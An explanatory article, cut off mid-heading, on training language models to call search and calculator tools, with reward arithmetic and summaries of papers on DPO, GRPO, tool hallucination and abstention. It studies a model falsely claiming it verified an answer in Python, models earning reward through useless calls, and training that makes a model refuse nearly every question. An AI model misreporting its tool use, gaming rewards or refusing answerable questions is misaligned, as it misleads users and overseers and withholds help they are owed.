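# Rewards for Tool Use: Training Language Models to Look Things Up and Calculate Instead of Guessing

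## How a language model calls a tool and how feedback changes its behaviour

Tool use means that a language model requests help from outside software while it writes an answer. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over possible continuations. Without tools, it can rely only on its weights, the numbers set by training, and its context, the text it has been given so far. The weights contain nothing about events after the end of the training data, and they are unreliable for long arithmetic. A search engine can supply recent facts and a calculator can do the arithmetic, but a model with access to these tools can just as easily answer from memory. Developers therefore train models to call tools, and much of this training uses feedback. A person, another model or a program scores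 what the model wrote, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more probable.

### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks for the product of 482,917 and 736,284. The software around the model has already put a description of the available tools into the context, and this description is the model's only connection to them. Lambert's textbook chapter *Tool Use & Function Calling* shows the usual form, which is a list in JSON (a text format for structured data) that gives each tool's name, purpose and arguments.

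The model now starts to write, and at some point it produces either the first digits of an answer or a marker that opens a tool call. If it opens a tool call, it then writes the name of a tool, such as a Python interpreter, and an argument, `print(482917 * 736284)`. A surrounding program recognises the request, runs the code and appends the result, 355564060428, to the context. Lambert calls this program the orchestrator in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*. The model then resumes writing, and because the twelve digits are now part of the text it conditions on, it only has to copy them into the final answer.

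A question about a recent fact follows the same route through a search engine. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, instructed a model to put its query between two search markers. Their software extracted the query, fetched three passages, inserted them into the text and let the model continue, with further searches if it wrote them, until it gave an answer or ran out of permitted actions. The complete record of reasoning, calls, results and answer is a trajectory. (Their search engine covered a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, which is a reminder that a tool supplies fresh facts only if somebody keeps its index fresh.)

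### Learning from demonstrations

The simplest way to teach tool use is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect trajectories of a person or a stronger model using the tool properly, then adjust the model's weights to make the tokens in those trajectories more probable. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

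The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says that fine-tuning teaches a model the format of calls and basic step-by-step patterns, but that the model gets no practice in recovering from its own errors or a failed search because it always continues from the expert's text during training. Similarly, the demonstrations for the multiplication show what a call to Python looks like, but they include no attempt in which the model guessed and got the product wrong.

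In *Toolformer*, an early system, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to call tools without demonstrations of whole tasks or judgements of its answers. They gave a model with 6.7 billion parameters a handful of examples per tool and had it insert candidate calls into ordinary web text. They ran the calls and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict, by at least a fixed margin, than either no call or a call without its result. They then fine-tuned the model on the text containing these calls, using the usual loss. Better prediction is a rough measure of a call's usefulness. For example, a Wikipedia search for "Fast train success", prompted by an advertising slogan, returned an irrelevant passage about a song but still lowered the loss.

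The trained model was somewhat selective about when it called a tool. On a set of factual sentences with a missing word, it called a tool for 40.3% of the examples under ordinary decoding. It scored 44.3 on the examples it completed without a call, compared with an average of 34.9 on all examples with tools switched off, so it called more often where its memory was weaker. When Schick and colleagues forced a call whenever the marker that opens a call was among the ten most likely tokens, the call rate rose to 98.1% and overall accuracy rose from 47.8 to 53.5, but the model was no longer selective. They also found that the model's decision to call a tool was sensitive to the exact wording of the input.

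### Learning from comparisons

Preference training adds a judgement that one response is better than another, which both of these methods lack. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, describes the standard procedure. After supervised fine-tuning, contractors ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs. In 2021, OpenAI had already applied comparisons to answers that its WebGPT system wrote using a web browser.

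The pairs train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. That value is the predicted probability that a judge prefers y⁺. If the reward model places a response with a calculator call two points above a guess, and the judge agrees, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the judge preferred the guess, the loss is 2.13. Only differences matter here, so a reward of 2 says nothing about whether a response is true.

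Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, and π(y|x) is the probability of writing y in reply to x. The second term penalises drift from π₀, and its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it was trained on, and that it also preserves variety in the responses. In tool use, the reward for a call has to outweigh the penalty for making calls more likely. For example, if the starting model opens a calculator call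 with probability 0.01 and training raises this to 0.90, the single token that opens the call adds β log 90, or about 4.5β, to the penalty whenever it occurs.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same objective permits a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO). The best possible policy for a given reward has an exact form, π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

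r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and too expensive to estimate in practice. It is the same for two responses to one prompt, however, so it cancels when this expression goes into the pairwise loss. What remains is the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Direct preference optimization trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or new responses from the model. Each step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. A developer could pair a preferred trajectory that calls the calculator with a rejected one that guesses.

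Li and colleagues doubt that this is enough for long tasks. DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so the model does not try new searches and see what they return, and a preference between two snippets does not identify which earlier search caused a later failure. Most of this criticism does not apply to shorter tasks such as the multiplication. A more basic problem affects them too, because a judge who does not work out the product may prefer whichever answer reads better.

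### Learning from checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with a program. Jin and colleagues gave a reward of 1 when the extracted answer matched the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. They gave no extra reward for searching. This is an outcome reward because it depends only on the end of the trajectory.

The most common algorithm in this line of work is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model produces a group of G attempts, 64 in that paper. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward Rᵢ with the others:

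Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G) ) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, and std is the standard deviation. DeepSeek's researchers scored attempts with a learned reward model. The version that checks answers instead, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), sets Rᵢ to 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise.

In eight attempts at the multiplication, a model might call Python three times and get the right product, and answer from memory five times and get it wrong. The mean reward is then 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The algorithm applies each attempt's advantage to every token the model wrote in that attempt, and limits the size of each update. This makes the tokens that opened the three Python calls more probable, even though the reward didn't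 include a bonus for calling a tool.

Under that mechanism, the model learns nothing when all eight attempts are wrong or all eight are right, because every reward then equals the mean. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops such groups from training. A model that never calls Python may therefore never learn that it helps, which is one reason to begin with fine-tuning, as *ReTool* (2025) does for a model with a code interpreter. Jin and colleagues did without this stage. Their prompt explained how to search, and that was enough for an untuned model to start.

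An outcome reward also doesn't distinguish useful steps from useless ones, so a pointless search in a successful attempt receives the same positive advantage as the search that found the answer. Developers can add step rewards for single decisions, and *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant of GRPO that scores each reasoning step.

"Habit" here means a higher probability of calling the tool on questions that need it, those beyond the model's knowledge boundary. A model can make more calls in total without forming this habit. Jin and colleagues found that their model searched more often as training went on, and in *ReTool* the share of code in responses rose while the calls moved earlier. Both trends are consistent with a growing habit, but these measurements do not separate questions that need a tool from questions the model answers reliably without one. Whether training favours a call in a given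 case depends on how the reward values correct answers, wrong answers, calls and abstentions.

### Why the loss skips the tool's text

A trajectory includes tool output, which the model did not write. This output is twelve digits in the multiplication example, but may be several long passages in a search task. Developers normally apply a mask, a list of zeros and ones that removes these tokens from the loss, so that they contribute nothing to the update. The output stays in the context because the model needs it.

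In the GRPO example, leaving out the mask would make the search engine's passage more probable after a correct answer and less probable after a wrong one, as though the model had chosen those words. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) describes this as training the model to generate external content at the expense of learning when and how to search. *ReToolSQL* (2026) adds that a model that queries databases might memorise the rows that come back.

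Experiments support the mask in reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it, using proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm than GRPO. The share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question sets, was 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without. In *Tool-Star* (2025), which combined search and Python in a 3-billion-parameter model, removing the mask made the reward fall quickly to −1. The researchers contrast this with earlier findings for single tools and suspect that feedback from several tools makes training less stable. In *R-Search* (2025), the mask covers the retrieved documents but not the model's restatement of the evidence, which is still used for training because the model wrote it.

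The case for masking tool output is less clear in supervised fine-tuning, where the loss carries no reward and predicting the output may teach the model what its actions do. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned models on 50,000 terminal sessions, with and without the terminal's replies in the loss. They then ran the same GRPO training on both versions, leaving the replies out of the loss. Scores were similar after fine-tuning. After GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict the replies solved 7.2% of a set of terminal tasks on a single attempt, against 5.6% for the one that had not. At 8 billion parameters, the model that had learned to predict them did worse on single attempts (11.0% against 12.3%) but better when any of 16 attempts could count (27.0% against 23.6%). These are command-line tasks with low scores, so the results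 provide little evidence about factual lookup, but they suggest that masking during fine-tuning may be a convention and not a requirement.

### Three failures that a reward has to tell apart

If the model answers the earlier multiplication with 355,564,118,902 without calling a tool, it has hallucinated, meaning it has presented a false statement as fact. Comparing the answer with the true product shows the error, and rewarding correct answers or penalizing wrong ones directly discourages such hallucinations.

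A tool hallucination is an error in the tool call. The model may request a tool called "big_multiply" that is not on the list, or send the numbers to a weather service. A program can catch an invented name by comparing the call with the declared tools. Made-up arguments are harder to catch. If the model passes 482,971 in place of 482,917, the request is well formed and Python returns the exact product of the wrong numbers, so the check has to compare the arguments with the question. The final answer does not reliably show whether the call was correct, because a model can make a senseless call, receive an error and still give the right answer from memory.

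Misreported tool use is a false statement to the user about which tool the model used or what the tool returned. Suppose the model guesses the product of two numbers correctly and adds that it verified the figure in Python, when it ran no code. An exact-match reward gives full credit, and GRPO then reinforces the whole response, including the false sentence. A human judge who sees only the final text may even prefer the response because the claim is reassuring. Catching this failure requires comparing the model's claims with the orchestrator's log of calls and results. Accurate reporting can also conflict with answering correctly. If a search returns an outdated page and the model reports its contents faithfully, the answer is wrong, and a reward based on the answer alone will discourage the accurate report as well.

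## What different rewards make worthwhile: memory, tool or no answer

If a reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, a tool call increases the expected reward whenever it makes a correct answer more likely. Developers often also penalise tool calls or wrong answers, or add bonuses for using tools. Simple arithmetic is enough to find the behaviour that earns the most reward under each rule, but training does not always produce it.

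Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly from memory, and q the probability that it answers correctly after a tool call. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −L and an abstention earns 0. A call costs c, which can stand for money, delay or computation. The average rewards are:

- memory: p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L
- tool: (1 + L)q − L − c
- abstention: 0

Calling therefore earns more than answering from memory when

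q − p > c / (1 + L)

and abstaining earns more than answering from memory when

p < L / (1 + L)

Abstaining also earns more than calling when q is below (L + c)/(1 + L). Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold for calling in *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding*. Their model watches live video and can answer at once, zoom in, retrieve earlier footage or wait for more frames.

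The penalty L appears in the denominator of the threshold for calling, so a heavier penalty for wrong answers makes a smaller gain in accuracy worth the cost of a call. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time from memory and 90% of the time with the tool, and a call costs 0.15:

| Penalty L | Memory | Tool | Abstention | Earns most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | memory |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0 | tool |
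| 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0 | tool |
| 9 | −1.00 | −0.15 | 0 | abstention |

Memory earns the most while L is below 0.5, the tool between 0.5 and 7.5, and abstention above 7.5.

These figures assume that the model always answers after a call. Suppose instead that the tool either supplies the right answer (90% of the time) or visibly fails, and that the model abstains after a failure. Calling then earns 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 whatever L is, which makes it the best choice at L = 9. But at L = 0 the model loses nothing by guessing after a failed call, so the reward does not encourage abstaining.

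Both p and q vary from question to question, and an average can hide this. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models a web search tool and asked them to describe people and things named in real chat logs. Searching every time raised GPT-5.5's average score only from 0.85 to 0.86. Searching only where it helped, on 39% of the questions, would have raised it to 0.94. That figure is an upper bound, because it requires knowing in advance how the model would score on each question with and without searching.

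Wu and colleagues also point out that a tool can at most make up the model's own shortfall, so q − p is at most 1 − p. With L = 0 and c = 0.15, no tool is worth calling once p exceeds 0.85. They trained small classifiers on the models' internal states to predict when a model needed help, and these were generally more accurate than the model's own report. Similar classifiers did not reliably predict whether the tool would help, which also depends on what the tool returns.

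### Charging for answers from memory

A developer who wants more tool calls can add a charge m for answering without one. Memory then earns (1 + L)p − L − m, and the threshold for calling becomes

q − p > (c − m) / (1 + L)

If m is larger than c, the right-hand side is negative, and calling can earn more reward even when it makes the answer less accurate. With L = 0, c = 0.05 and m = 0.30, the threshold is −0.25. A model that is right 80% of the time from memory and 56% of the time with the tool earns an average of 0.50 from memory and 0.51 by calling, so it gets slightly more reward by calling even though its accuracy falls by 24 percentage points.

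A penalty for wrong answers limits this damage. At L = 1, the same charges give a threshold of −0.125. The charge can also push the model towards abstaining if it applies only to answers. With m = 0.30, no penalty for wrong answers (L = 0) and no tool worth calling, abstaining earns more than answering whenever p is below 0.30.

### Bonuses and penalties under GRPO

Developers can describe the same incentive as a bonus for calling or a penalty for not calling. Suppose one developer adds 0.3 to the reward of every trajectory with a call, and another subtracts 0.3 from every trajectory without one. Every trajectory then gets 0.3 more under the bonus than under the penalty. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, so this difference cancels, and the standard deviation is the same in both schemes. The updates are therefore identical, provided that the penalty also covers abstentions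 made without a call. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on visual agents, gives the general result that GRPO's advantages stay the same when a developer adds a constant to every reward in a group or multiplies every reward by a positive constant.

Consider eight attempts at one question. Three call the tool and are right. Five answer from memory, and one of these is right. With L = 0, the advantages are:

| Reward rule | Right, with a call (3) | Right, from memory (1) | Wrong, from memory (4) |
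|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Charge of 0.15 per call | +0.91 | +1.25 | −0.99 |
| Bonus of 0.3 for calling | +1.11 | +0.63 | −0.99 |
| Penalty of 0.3 for not calling | +1.11 | +0.63 | −0.99 |

Rewarding only correctness favours calling the tool here, as in the multiplication example, but it reinforces the lucky guess as much as each successful call. If each call also carries a penalty, the lucky guess is reinforced more than a successful call, although the overall update still favours calling because of the four wrong guesses.

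A conditional bonus, given only when the answer is correct, would produce the same advantages as the flat bonus in this group because all three calls led to right answers. If one of them had led to a wrong answer, that attempt would have an advantage of −0.33 under the flat bonus, compared with −0.86 for a wrong answer from memory. Under the conditional bonus, both would have −0.77, so calling the tool would not reduce the penalty for a wrong answer.

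The flat and conditional bonuses differ most on hard questions with a useless tool. If p = 0.10, q = 0 and c = 0.05, a flat bonus of 0.30 makes a call worth 0.25, more than the 0.10 from answering from memory. With the conditional bonus, the call is worth −0.05.

Several systems give a bonus for tool calls only when the answer is right. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward formula for DeepEyes, a model that zooms in on images. A trajectory gets an extra point if its answer is right and it contains at least one call. In *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains a search agent, the bonus is 0.5% of the answer reward per call, up to 15% at thirty calls. The researchers tied the bonus to the answer reward because an unconditional bonus could encourage redundant searches. Their version still rewards thirty calls more than one when the answer is right,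 though they also penalise repetitive trajectories.

*FaithEyes* (2026) reports a problem with the conditional bonus. When the model cannot answer a question, even a well-made call earns no bonus, so the model has no incentive to keep its calls working. In the researchers' comparison, the number of calls fell sharply towards zero under a conditional bonus and did not recover. They avoided this by scoring the share of helpful calls separately from the final answer. Unlike a flat bonus, this score gives no reward for a useless call.

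GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can also make the size of a bonus or penalty irrelevant. Suppose three of eight attempts call the tool and all eight are wrong. A flat bonus for calling gives each attempt that calls an advantage of +1.29 and each answer from memory −0.77, whether the bonus is 0.3 or 0.001. If all eight are right, a penalty of any size for calling gives each attempt that calls −1.29. *ViRA* includes a more extreme case, where eleven of twelve attempts have equal rewards and one has slightly less. That attempt gets an advantage of −3.32, compared with only −1 for a wrong answer when half the group is right.

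A tiny penalty for calling the tool can therefore have a strong effect on easy questions, even if it barely moves the threshold for calling. The developer may want that effect on easy questions, but the model could also learn to avoid the tool on questions that need it. Dividing rewards by a number shared across the whole training batch preserves their relative size on different questions. *ViRA* does this, as does RLOO++, which *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) tests on mathematical problems.

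### When no attempt calls the tool

When all eight attempts in a group answer from memory, the model learns nothing from them about calling a tool, even if some are right and some wrong. The advantages add up to zero, so they have no net effect on the decision not to call, which all eight attempts share. No attempt earns a bonus for calling, and a penalty for not calling lowers all eight rewards equally and cancels out. A model that calls a tool with probability 0.01 produces such a group 92% of the time.

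This makes it hard to restore tool use once it has become rare. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) trained a model to reason about images with or without a zoom tool, under a constraint that balanced the two modes. A model trained without the constraint from the start came to reason mostly without the tool early in training, and it did worse on tasks that required fine visual detail.

Li, Gao and colleagues saw a similar loss. They normally gave a reward when a tool's evidence made the correct answer more likely and the final answer was right. Their 7-billion-parameter model zoomed in for 12.3% of questions after training with this reward, but never after training without it. Their 8-billion-parameter model zoomed in for 25.8% of questions with the reward and 15.1% without it. The starting rates may explain some of the difference between the two models, because before this training the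 smaller one zoomed in for 0.06% of questions and the larger one for 25.6%.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

With L = 0, the threshold for abstaining is zero, so a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) centres its explanation of why hallucinations persist on this incentive. The paper proves that if a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

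They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers who optimise models for such tests may therefore be encouraging hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion article to the paper, also attributes hallucination to standard training and evaluation procedures that reward guessing. The argument concerns what maximises a score, and does not measure how much of a particular model's guessing comes from this incentive.

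The paper offers a separate explanation for these errors. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model with only its initial training on text to hallucinate on at least 20% of questions about birthdays. In the notation above, these questions have a low p, and a search can help most with them.

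But search does not remove the incentive to guess. As they point out, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer. Their proposal is to state a confidence target t in each question's instructions, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and give 0 for "I don't know". Substituting L = t/(1 − t) into L/(1 + L) gives t, so answering pays exactly when the model's chance of being right exceeds the target. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

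### When penalties lead a model to refuse everything

Kalai and colleagues propose this rule for evaluations, but developers can also use it as a training reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with this reward can produce a model that refuses nearly every question, including those it would answer correctly.

Let v be an internal score such that the model answers with probability σ(v) and otherwise abstains. Raising v changes the average reward at the rate

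σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × [ (1 + L)p − L ]

The KL penalty pulls v back towards its starting value v₀ with strength

β σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × (v − v₀)

Both expressions contain the factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. So the reward for answering easy questions and the pull towards the model's old behaviour both weaken as the model stops answering.

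The collapse requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose reward on average, which means average accuracy is below L/(1 + L). Abstention must be a discrete action that replaces the answer. Finally, v must depend on a bounded internal signal shared by all questions, so that lowering v for hard questions also lowers it for easy ones. If every question had its own independent v, training would settle close to the correct threshold.

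For example, a model might get half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, with L = 4.5. The threshold for answering is 0.82. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average and answering a hard one loses 3.40, so answering everything loses 1.475 per question and the shared part of v falls. In a simulation with this mix, the trained policy answered no questions, while the best policy answered up to 47%, depending on how well the internal signal separated easy questions from hard ones.

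Che and colleagues prove that, under these conditions and some further technical ones, the average training reward rises towards zero, which is the reward for abstaining on everything. The gap shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. A developer watching the reward curve would see steady improvement while the model was giving up on answering. The model can recover, but this can take exponentially long.

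GRPO also changes the penalty. When answers are rare, a group usually contains at most one answer. In a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the value of L, so the effective penalty is 1 and the effective threshold is 0.5. At L = 4.5, the update encourages answers to questions on which the model is right between 50% and 82% of the time, even though the reward was meant to discourage them.

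*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a related loss of information. An earlier method had put a confidence target in each prompt and trained with GRPO, but the model behaved almost identically at every target. Most groups contained only one or two distinct reward values, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap between two values. The new method drops this division and scales down the rewards at high targets as training progresses, so that large penalties don't destabilise it. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Penalties for wrong answers therefore do not always make a model refuse every question. The low targets in the training mix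 may have helped by lowering the penalty for answering everything.

Che and colleagues also tested their prediction on language models answering short factual questions. They used an algorithm that does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion could not be the cause. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering, across 500 easy questions, fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

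Their proposed repair removes abstention from training. The model always answers and also reports a confidence k between 0 and 1, and its reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − k)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term makes honest confidence the best report. The weight α has to be greater than 1, because with α = 0 a model that is right less than half the time can earn more by getting worse and reporting low confidence. The developer applies a threshold to the confidence only at deployment, and the system withholds answers below it. With α = 2, the share of questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered under this scheme rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added component, so they have not shown that the repair works when the model states its confidence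 in words.

The experiments used one family of models and question sets chosen so that answering everything would lose reward. They also required the model to choose between answering and refusing in its first token, and free-form refusals may behave differently. Models without tools could plausibly lose reward by answering everything. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 leaderboard with L = 1 on which at least 33 of more than 36 leading models had negative scores.

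A tool can remove that condition by raising accuracy, but only if the model calls it during training. Che and colleagues suggest that training data with retrieved documents may already have the same effect, which would help explain why some other projects have trained abstention successfully. By the arithmetic above, calling the tool on every question and then answering loses reward only if average accuracy with the tool is below (L + c)/(1 + L), or about 0.85 for L = 4.5 and c = 0.15.

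## Experiments that train on comparisons between answers

What a model learns from preference training depends on what the judge can see. A judge may see only the final answer, both the answer and the tool calls, or the state of a database after the model has finished.

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was an early attempt to use human comparisons to train a model to look things up. OpenAI gave a version of GPT-3 a text-based web browser in which it could search, follow links and quote passages as references. People first answered questions in the same browser, and the model learned to imitate them. Judges then compared pairs of the model's answers, along with their references, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the judges' choices. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest predicted reward. This method, called best-of-n selection, leaves the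 model's weights unchanged.

Judges preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit, where most of the questions came from, 69% of the time. These rates measure preference, not accuracy. The WebGPT paper warns that a capable model could pick sources that judges find convincing even if those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The comparisons also provide little information about when to search, because both answers in a pair normally came from browsing.

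### Ranking a call, a question and an invention

Later projects replaced the human judges. They sampled several responses from a model and let a program or another model decide which was better. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, did this in a training method called Relign. It gives the model two alternatives to calling a tool, which are to ask the user for missing information or to ask for different tools. They call these indecisive actions. Relign ranks a correct call above an indecisive action, and an indecisive action above a hallucinated call. (Their definition of a hallucinated call also covers malformed requests and pointless repetition of an earlier call.)

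This ranking produces three types of pair. The examples below are invented for illustration and do not come from the training data. They assume that the model has a tool that tracks orders by number.

| Type of pair | User's request | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct over indecisive | "Where is order 58213?" | Call the tool with 58213 | Ask for the order number |
| Indecisive over hallucinated | "Where is my order?" | Ask for the order number | Call the tool with 10001, an invented number |
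| Correct over hallucinated | "Where is order 58213?" | Call the tool with 58213 | Call the tool with 10001 |

The first type keeps the model from asking questions all the time, and the second gives it a better option than inventing an argument.

Xu and colleagues started with 10,000 tasks from ToolBench, a collection built on thousands of real web services. They left 4,000 unchanged, gave 3,000 the wrong tools and removed necessary information from the other 3,000. Supervised fine-tuning on these tasks taught the model when to use the indecisive actions. They then sampled ten attempts per round from the fine-tuned model, had GPT-4o sort the actions into the three classes, and trained with DPO on the resulting 14,000 to 19,000 pairs, depending on the model.

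For testing, they used 348 solvable tasks from StableToolBench, a more stable version of ToolBench's test, and added 610 unsolvable variants with missing information or unsuitable tools. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the results were:

| Training | Hallucinated calls | Tasks completed without a hallucinated result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.8% | 65.3% |
| Fine-tuning on indecisive actions | 23.4% | 69.6% |
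| DPO alone | 46.1% | 66.3% |
| Relign (fine-tuning, then DPO) | 14.6% | 77.2% |

Training on demonstrations produced most of the drop in hallucinated calls. DPO added a useful further reduction but did little alone, probably because when a model almost never asks for information, few of the pairs can include an example of it asking.

In one of Xu and colleagues' test cases, a user asked for the translated document "for the job in the project" without identifying the job or the project. The baseline model invented the identifiers "project123" and "job123", and the tool responded as if they were real. The Relign model instead tried to list the available projects, received an error about a missing access token, and went back to the user.

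Two features of the evaluation make the improvement harder to interpret. A task in which the model makes no call counts as having no hallucinated calls, so a model can lower its rate just by making fewer calls. One of the other models, ToolLLaMA, went from 3.7 calls per task to 0.9. Making fewer calls is often right on this test, where nearly two thirds of the tasks are unsolvable, but the proportion may be very different in ordinary use. The second feature is that GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and graded the results, so a model could learn to make errors that GPT-4o misses without lowering its score. In a check against human annotators, GPT-4o's labels were right in 139 of 150 cases.

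Relign's ranking also doesn't include answers from memory. Relign trains a model to avoid bad tool calls, which is a different problem from getting it to look up facts.

### Right with tools, wrong without

Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, built pairs of responses that contrast using a tool with relying on memory. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, once with access to a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine and a translator, and once without. When the model was right with the tools and wrong without them, the first response became the preferred example for DPO and the second became the rejected one.

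One of their examples shows the contrast such a pair can capture. When asked to total a medical bill, the model answered $477 without tools. With the calculator, it entered the whole sum and got the correct total of $482.

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, both with and without tool calls. The table gives accuracy in per cent on held-out questions, including two sets they did not use for training. NQ-Open consists of real Google queries, and PopQA contains questions about obscure subjects.

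| Method | TriviaQA | GSM8K | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 77.5 | 63.2 | 41.1 | 31.6 |
| Tools, no training | 75.0 | 58.4 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| Tools, supervised fine-tuning | 78.9 | 61.3 | 40.6 | 35.3 |
| Tools, DPO | 73.9 | 57.1 | 37.8 | 33.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 3.7 percentage points on PopQA is the difference between supervised fine-tuning and no tools. DPO gained only 1.9 points over no tools, and 0.4 points (four questions out of 1,000) over the untrained model with tools. On the other three sets, the DPO model scored below the untrained model with the same tools.

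Training on these pairs hardly changed how often the model called a tool. The rate rose from 37.0 to 38.0 calls per 100 responses on PopQA, and from 14.5 to 17.3 on TriviaQA. This may be because Luo and colleagues required the preferred response to come from a run with tools available, but did not require the model to have used one. The untrained model seldom called a tool on TriviaQA or GSM8K, so many pairs probably contained no information about tool calling, because both answers came from memory and one was right by luck or because of the different prompt.

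In the version that Luo and colleagues ran on the held-out questions, each pair compared two single responses instead of whole conversations, so the model could learn to request a search but not how to use the results. When they used whole conversations, the DPO loss included the tool's text. They consider the right way to train on such conversations an open question.

The tools also limited accuracy. More calls would not raise it if the searches missed the answer or the model entered the wrong calculation. On PopQA, only about 35% of the results contained the correct answer before training. In one TriviaQA example, the model correctly named Hawaii as Nicole Kidman's birthplace without tools, but with tools it searched for her name, got a page about one of her films, and gave no answer. In a GSM8K example, it divided by four instead of multiplying, so the calculator's exact result led it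 to the wrong answer.

The supervised experiments are stronger evidence for the same point. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned only on correct answers that used a tool, the model's calls per 100 responses on the TriviaQA validation questions rose from 14.5 to 67.0, and accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.9%. Including correct answers from memory in the training data reduced calls on TriviaQA to 6.6 but left them nearly unchanged on PopQA, at 34.7 compared with 36.2. This is closer to what a developer wants, because the model kept calling the tool where its memory was weakest. However, this result came from ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of examples, not from training on comparisons.

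### Pairs from failed branches

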